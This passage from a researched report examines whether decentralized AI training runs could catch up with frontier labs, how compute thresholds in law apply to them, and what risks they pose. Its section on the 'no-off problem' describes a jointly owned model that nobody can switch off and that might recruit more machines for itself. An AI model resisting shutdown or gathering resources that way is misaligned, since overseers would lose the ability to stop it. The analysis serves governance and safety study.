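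A bolder prediction failed. In April, BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to cryptocurrency developers, reported in *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) that Teutonic planned its trillion-parameter run for the second half of May. It also wrote beforehand that failure would make Covenant-72B look like a ceiling rather than a foundation. Dendrite Holdings eventually published a model from the project, Teutonic-I 10B, that is about a hundredth of the planned size. One missed deadline can't show that decentralized training has reached its limit, but the plan was never realistic, because training a trillion parameters on 20 tokens each would have taken 250 times Covenant-72B's compute.

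Even supporters disagree about which method could reach the frontier. Cruz sees no viable path for methods that give every participant a full copy of the model, because they have a memory limit and extra copies bring diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen nodes. Epoch AI is more optimistic that developers can combine such methods with compression to train much larger models. Who is right depends on how much learning is lost with many copies, which nobody has measured beyond 16 copies in a controlled test. Cruz prefers a pipeline of single chips, which avoids the memory limit but requires long chains of machines to stay online.

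### What could slow the frontier

Decentralized runs could also catch up if frontier growth slows. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Runs longer than that make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, frontier growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Decentralized runs, at their recent rate of 4.8-fold a year, would then need about 26 years to catch up.

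Companies could make up the difference by using more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, more than the estimated rent for a decentralized frontier-scale run.

A legal limit could have a much larger effect. If an agreement capped companies' training runs at 10^27 FLOP but did not effectively control pooled clusters, g_f would be 1. Decentralized runs would then catch up in 2.5 years if they grew 20-fold a year, or in 4.9 years if they grew 4.8-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase they would need is within Epoch AI's higher ceiling. A cap that limits companies without effectively controlling pooled hardware is therefore the most plausible way for a decentralized run to become the largest in the world.

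Frontier companies own the data centers they would link, so a training run spread across them could be at the frontier from the start. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion in deals with fiber companies to connect its sites.

### Scenarios to watch

The scenarios below start in December 2026, with a gap of 2,000 and Covenant-72B as the largest decentralized run. Ceilings are fixed multiples of Covenant-72B's compute. The record since 2024 best fits growth at the recent rate or slower, but a single large run could change that.

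| Scenario | Yearly growth, decentralized and frontier | Ceiling | Result | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth without limit | 20-fold and 5-fold | None | Catches up in 5.5 years | Runs of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027 and 2 × 10^26 by the end of 2028 |
| Fast growth with payment | 20-fold and 5-fold | 5,000 times | Gap narrows to about 40 in 2.8 years, then widens | A 10^25 FLOP run by the end of 2027 and a network that pays billions of dollars a year for training |
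| Fast growth on goodwill | 20-fold and 5-fold | 50 times | Gap narrows to about 330 in 1.3 years, then widens | A 10^25 FLOP run mostly on volunteers' machines, with little growth afterward |
| Recent growth continues | 4.8-fold and 5-fold | Not reached within 5 years | Gap is about 2,500 after 5 years | A run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2027 |
| Slower growth | 2.7-fold and 5-fold | Not reached within 5 years | Gap is about 40,000 after 5 years | No run much above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2027, and more teams moving to single clusters |
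| Frontier slows | 4.8-fold and 2.5-fold | 5,000 times | Gap narrows to about 60 in 5.4 years, then widens | Largest company runs still near 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2027 |
| Companies capped at 10^27 FLOP | 4.8-fold to 20-fold, and none | 5,000 times | Catches up in 2.5 to 4.9 years | An enforced limit on companies while pooled runs keep growing |

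## Judging whether a run below the frontier can still be dangerous

In most of these scenarios, decentralized runs stay behind the leading companies. This matters a lot to a project that wants customers, who will compare its model with the best one available. It matters less to anyone worried about harm, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become safer when a company released a better one.

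The frontier moves as the best models improve, but a given level of dangerous capability stays fixed. Barnett defines that level with the category "catastrophically dangerous", which covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help someone build such a model, and models that people could modify to do either. A model that looks harmless on release may therefore qualify. Barnett warns that nobody can tell what a system will be able to do before training it, so governments may learn where the dangerous level was only after someone has passed it.

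### Why a fixed standard gets easier to reach

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. Frontier growth, which works against a project trying to catch up, drops out of the formula when the standard is fixed. The yearly saving in compute, r, takes its place and works in the project's favor:

t = ln(gap) ÷ (ln g_d + ln r)

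Suppose the standard is what GPT-6 Astra could do in September 2026, and decentralized runs start 2,000 times smaller and keep growing 4.8-fold a year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, they reach the standard in:

7.6 ÷ (1.57 + 1.10) ≈ 2.8 years

If it falls tenfold a year, the runs need about two years. They would never catch up with a frontier that grows fivefold a year.

Estimates of r vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Scher's figure covers only "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed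 to repeat what a frontier model has already done falls, which is the relevant kind for a project behind the frontier.

A common method is to pick a capability score, find the first model that reached it, and measure how much less compute later models needed to match it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method and reports that the compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

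The next table uses Ho's best guess and range. GPT-5, for example, took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 66 times as much as a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, a 66-fold reduction takes about 1.8 years, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would match GPT-5 in mid-2027.

| Model to match | Size of the new run | Need falls 2-fold a year | Need falls 10-fold a year | Need falls 50-fold a year |
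|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 10^25 FLOP | April 2028 | June 2026 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 10^24 FLOP | August 2031 | June 2027 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 10^25 FLOP | 2033 | 2028 | 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 10^24 FLOP | 2036 | 2029 | 2028 |

Past models give a rough check on how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls, but their results conflict. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2023. Google's Gemma 2 27B came close in June 2024, scoring 122 with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and Gemma 3 27B passed it in March 2025, scoring 131 with a ninth. This implies that the compute needed fell three- to sixfold a year. But Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150 with 11 times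 as much compute. If 148 counts as a match, the compute needed fell at a rate of about 170-fold a year.

The second result is less reliable because it uses Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels "speculative". It also depends on the choice of earlier model. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, so starting from Grok 4 would make later progress look even faster.

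### Why a small decentralized run may gain less

Ho thinks that much of the measured saving comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of that data is the output of a larger model, and training on it is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A decentralized project can get the same saving only if somebody else has trained a larger model and lets others use its outputs.

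The saving may also be smaller for smaller runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as compute increases. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the apparent improvement in companies' methods may therefore have come from building bigger runs. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates the results to 10^23.

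Decentralized projects have so far captured little of the saving. Covenant-72B came two years and eight months after LLaMA-2-70B and roughly matched it with a little over half the compute, an efficiency gain of only about 1.2-fold a year. Google's Gemma 2 9B used slightly less compute than Covenant-72B and was already six points ahead of LLaMA-2-70B on Epoch AI's index in June 2024. At 1.2-fold a year, decentralized runs would take about 4.3 years to reach Astra's 2026 level, instead of two or three. However, a team that used better data and did more training after pretraining could make up much of this difference in a single run.

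None of these figures measures danger directly. A capability index averages many skills, so a model could be weak overall but good enough at one dangerous task. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

### What the legal thresholds cover

Lawmakers often use training compute as a rough substitute for capability, since a developer can calculate it before training begins. The EU AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), these models must undergo safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish safety information and report incidents, and they may not make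 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million.

Neither law bans training runs above a certain size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model.

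The table compares these thresholds with the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP that Covenant-72B used. The last column uses the earlier estimate for rented servers in late 2026.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Compared with Covenant-72B | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, proposed treaty | Approval and monitoring | One forty-eighth | $74,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP, proposed treaty | Prohibition | 2 times | $7 million |
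| 10^25 FLOP, EU AI Act | Safety evaluations and red-teaming | 21 times | $74 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 | Transparency and incident reporting | 210 times | $740 million |

Covenant's network would have reached the treaty's limit in about five months at full speed. Reaching the EU threshold would take either a network about as powerful as Folding@home at its peak, running for 100 days, or a sponsor with tens of millions of dollars. SB 53's threshold is much harder to reach, since the $740 million needed is more than 13 times the value of all the new tokens Bittensor issues in 100 days. In Rahman's model, dispersing hardware raises costs but does not rule out runs above current thresholds.

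Legal thresholds count every operation, including those wasted because the run is spread out. At the middle efficiency estimate, a decentralized run that reached 10^25 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained on a single cluster with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A decentralized project would therefore come under the law with a slightly weaker model than a company using a single cluster would.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz reassured Transformer's readers that only around a dozen companies own enough compute, but they were referring to frontier runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about a hundredth of the hardware, and far more companies, universities and governments have that much. Epoch AI's study of decentralized training similarly concludes that if enforcement relies on finding large data centers, decentralized projects limit how small a model regulators can control.

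Crossing a threshold doesn't make a model dangerous. GPT-4 used twice the EU's limit, yet it looks weak next to later models. Proposed international limits also vary. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposals for outright bans starting at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a proposal as low as 10^21. The proposed treaty explains that its own limit is low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities.

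Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, and regulators have reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators who could not review that many would want to raise the threshold. But they would have to lower it to keep it tied to the same level of capability. If the compute needed to reach that level falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 after three years, which is less than Covenant-72B used.

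### When no one can switch the model off

Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralized training could spread dangerous capabilities to more people, make compute thresholds easier to avoid, and leave nobody able to shut a model down. Long, who supports decentralized training, calls this last concern the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning, the plan in which contributors jointly own and run a model.

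If a company discovers that its model is dangerous, a few people can cut the power to its servers. A model divided among many owners keeps working as long as enough of them stay online to hold all its parts. Nearly all of them would have to disconnect at about the same time to stop it. Owners who earn money from the model would have a reason to refuse, and newcomers could replace those who left. Long adds that a model able to influence people could recruit more machines for itself, even without being conscious or having goals of its own.

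How hard a training run is to stop depends partly on how the network checks contributions. Long describes a system that takes a deposit from each participant, checks some of their work and destroys the deposits of those it catches cheating. Outsiders willing to lose enough deposits could still ruin a dangerous run by submitting bad updates. Nearly perfect checks that took little compute would remove this last resort. They would also make large open networks much more practical, so solving one of the field's main technical problems would make the no-off problem worse.

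Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from publishing a model's weights. Running a published model for many users still takes specialized hardware, usually in large clusters where authorities can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might give them nowhere to intervene. The distinction is sound for large-scale use but weaker for a single attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

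So far, the no-off problem is mostly hypothetical. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis could each have stopped their own runs, and the people behind Covenant-72B disagreed about who could stop the payments that kept participants involved. A much larger network would probably also depend on payments, and on cloud companies that could refuse to rent it servers. Runs near the frontier need expensive chips that few companies make, so governing them would not require total control of computing infrastructure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more sweeping view from a scholar named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require such control. His view would become more plausible if ordinary computers could train dangerous models.

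### Whether openness and shared control make up for it

Long argues that Protocol Learning would reduce risk overall, despite the no-off problem. Because the data and methods would be public, nobody could secretly train a model to behave badly in particular situations. Nor could anyone remove the safeguards and distribute a harmful version, since no participant could extract the full weights.

Shared control protects against one reckless person. Someone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can retrain it for any purpose, while a participant in Long's network would have to persuade the others. But the same need for agreement causes the no-off problem, because many owners would have to agree before the model could be stopped. Their income depends on the model, so they may be slow to accept that it is dangerous.

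The argument from transparency is weaker. Long argues that open training removes all risk of hidden dangerous behavior, including unintended behavior. Public data would help outsiders look for deliberate tampering, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's behavior from its training data. They therefore test models after training, and some of those tests would be impossible if nobody could extract the weights. Long also hopes that developers would race less, but this depends on networks gathering more hardware than the largest companies, which looks unlikely.

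The protections also disappear if the project publishes the weights, as most decentralized projects have done. Every copy then runs separately, so shutting down the network would not stop the model. A decentralized run can either limit copying or avoid creating a jointly run model that is hard to stop, but it is difficult to see how it could do both without giving someone central control.

### Whether open-weight models already create the same danger

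Anyone can already download a capable model that no company supervises. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers have less opportunity to prepare for. Covenant-72B was more than two years and eight months behind the frontier when its results came out, so it offered attackers almost nothing useful that they couldn't already download.

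The same holds for specific dangerous skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI measured a similar gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A model can therefore be months behind the frontier and still be useful to criminals.

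Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized training by its "marginal risk", or how much danger it adds to what already exists. By that test, a decentralized model trained from scratch adds very little danger today. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve in time.

A decentralized project is harder to dismiss as a danger if it starts with someone else's open-weight model, because it can spend all its compute on reinforcement learning, which tolerates slow links. INTELLECT-2 barely improved its starting model this way, so a large gain is possible but no project has achieved one. That possibility means open-weight releases do not make decentralized training irrelevant, because they also give it a much better starting point.

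The comparison would change if companies stopped releasing such models, as Long expects. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training would then matter more. Governments could also restrict releases. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk did not seem to cover open models. For now, that leaves releases largely up to the developers.

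The proposed treaty would prevent new releases of models like Kimi K2.5, which was trained with nearly six times the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but it could not remove models already released. AISI notes that people can copy released weights and permanently remove their safeguards, and Barnett considers it effectively impossible to stop people from running a model small enough for unmonitored hardware. A decentralized run under the treaty would therefore add danger only if it produced a better model than the best open-weight one released before the treaty.

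Kimi K2.5 used about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. At their recent growth rate, decentralized developers would reach that amount in about 1.6 years, and they might then match Kimi K2.5 if their methods and data were equally good. Renting servers for the run would cost roughly $43 million. The best open-weight model would probably be stronger by the time governments signed a treaty, so matching it would take more compute. If the treaty's restrictions on AI research worked, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would also fall more slowly. But companies would no longer be releasing better models every few months, so each further improvement in decentralized training would add to what an attacker could do.
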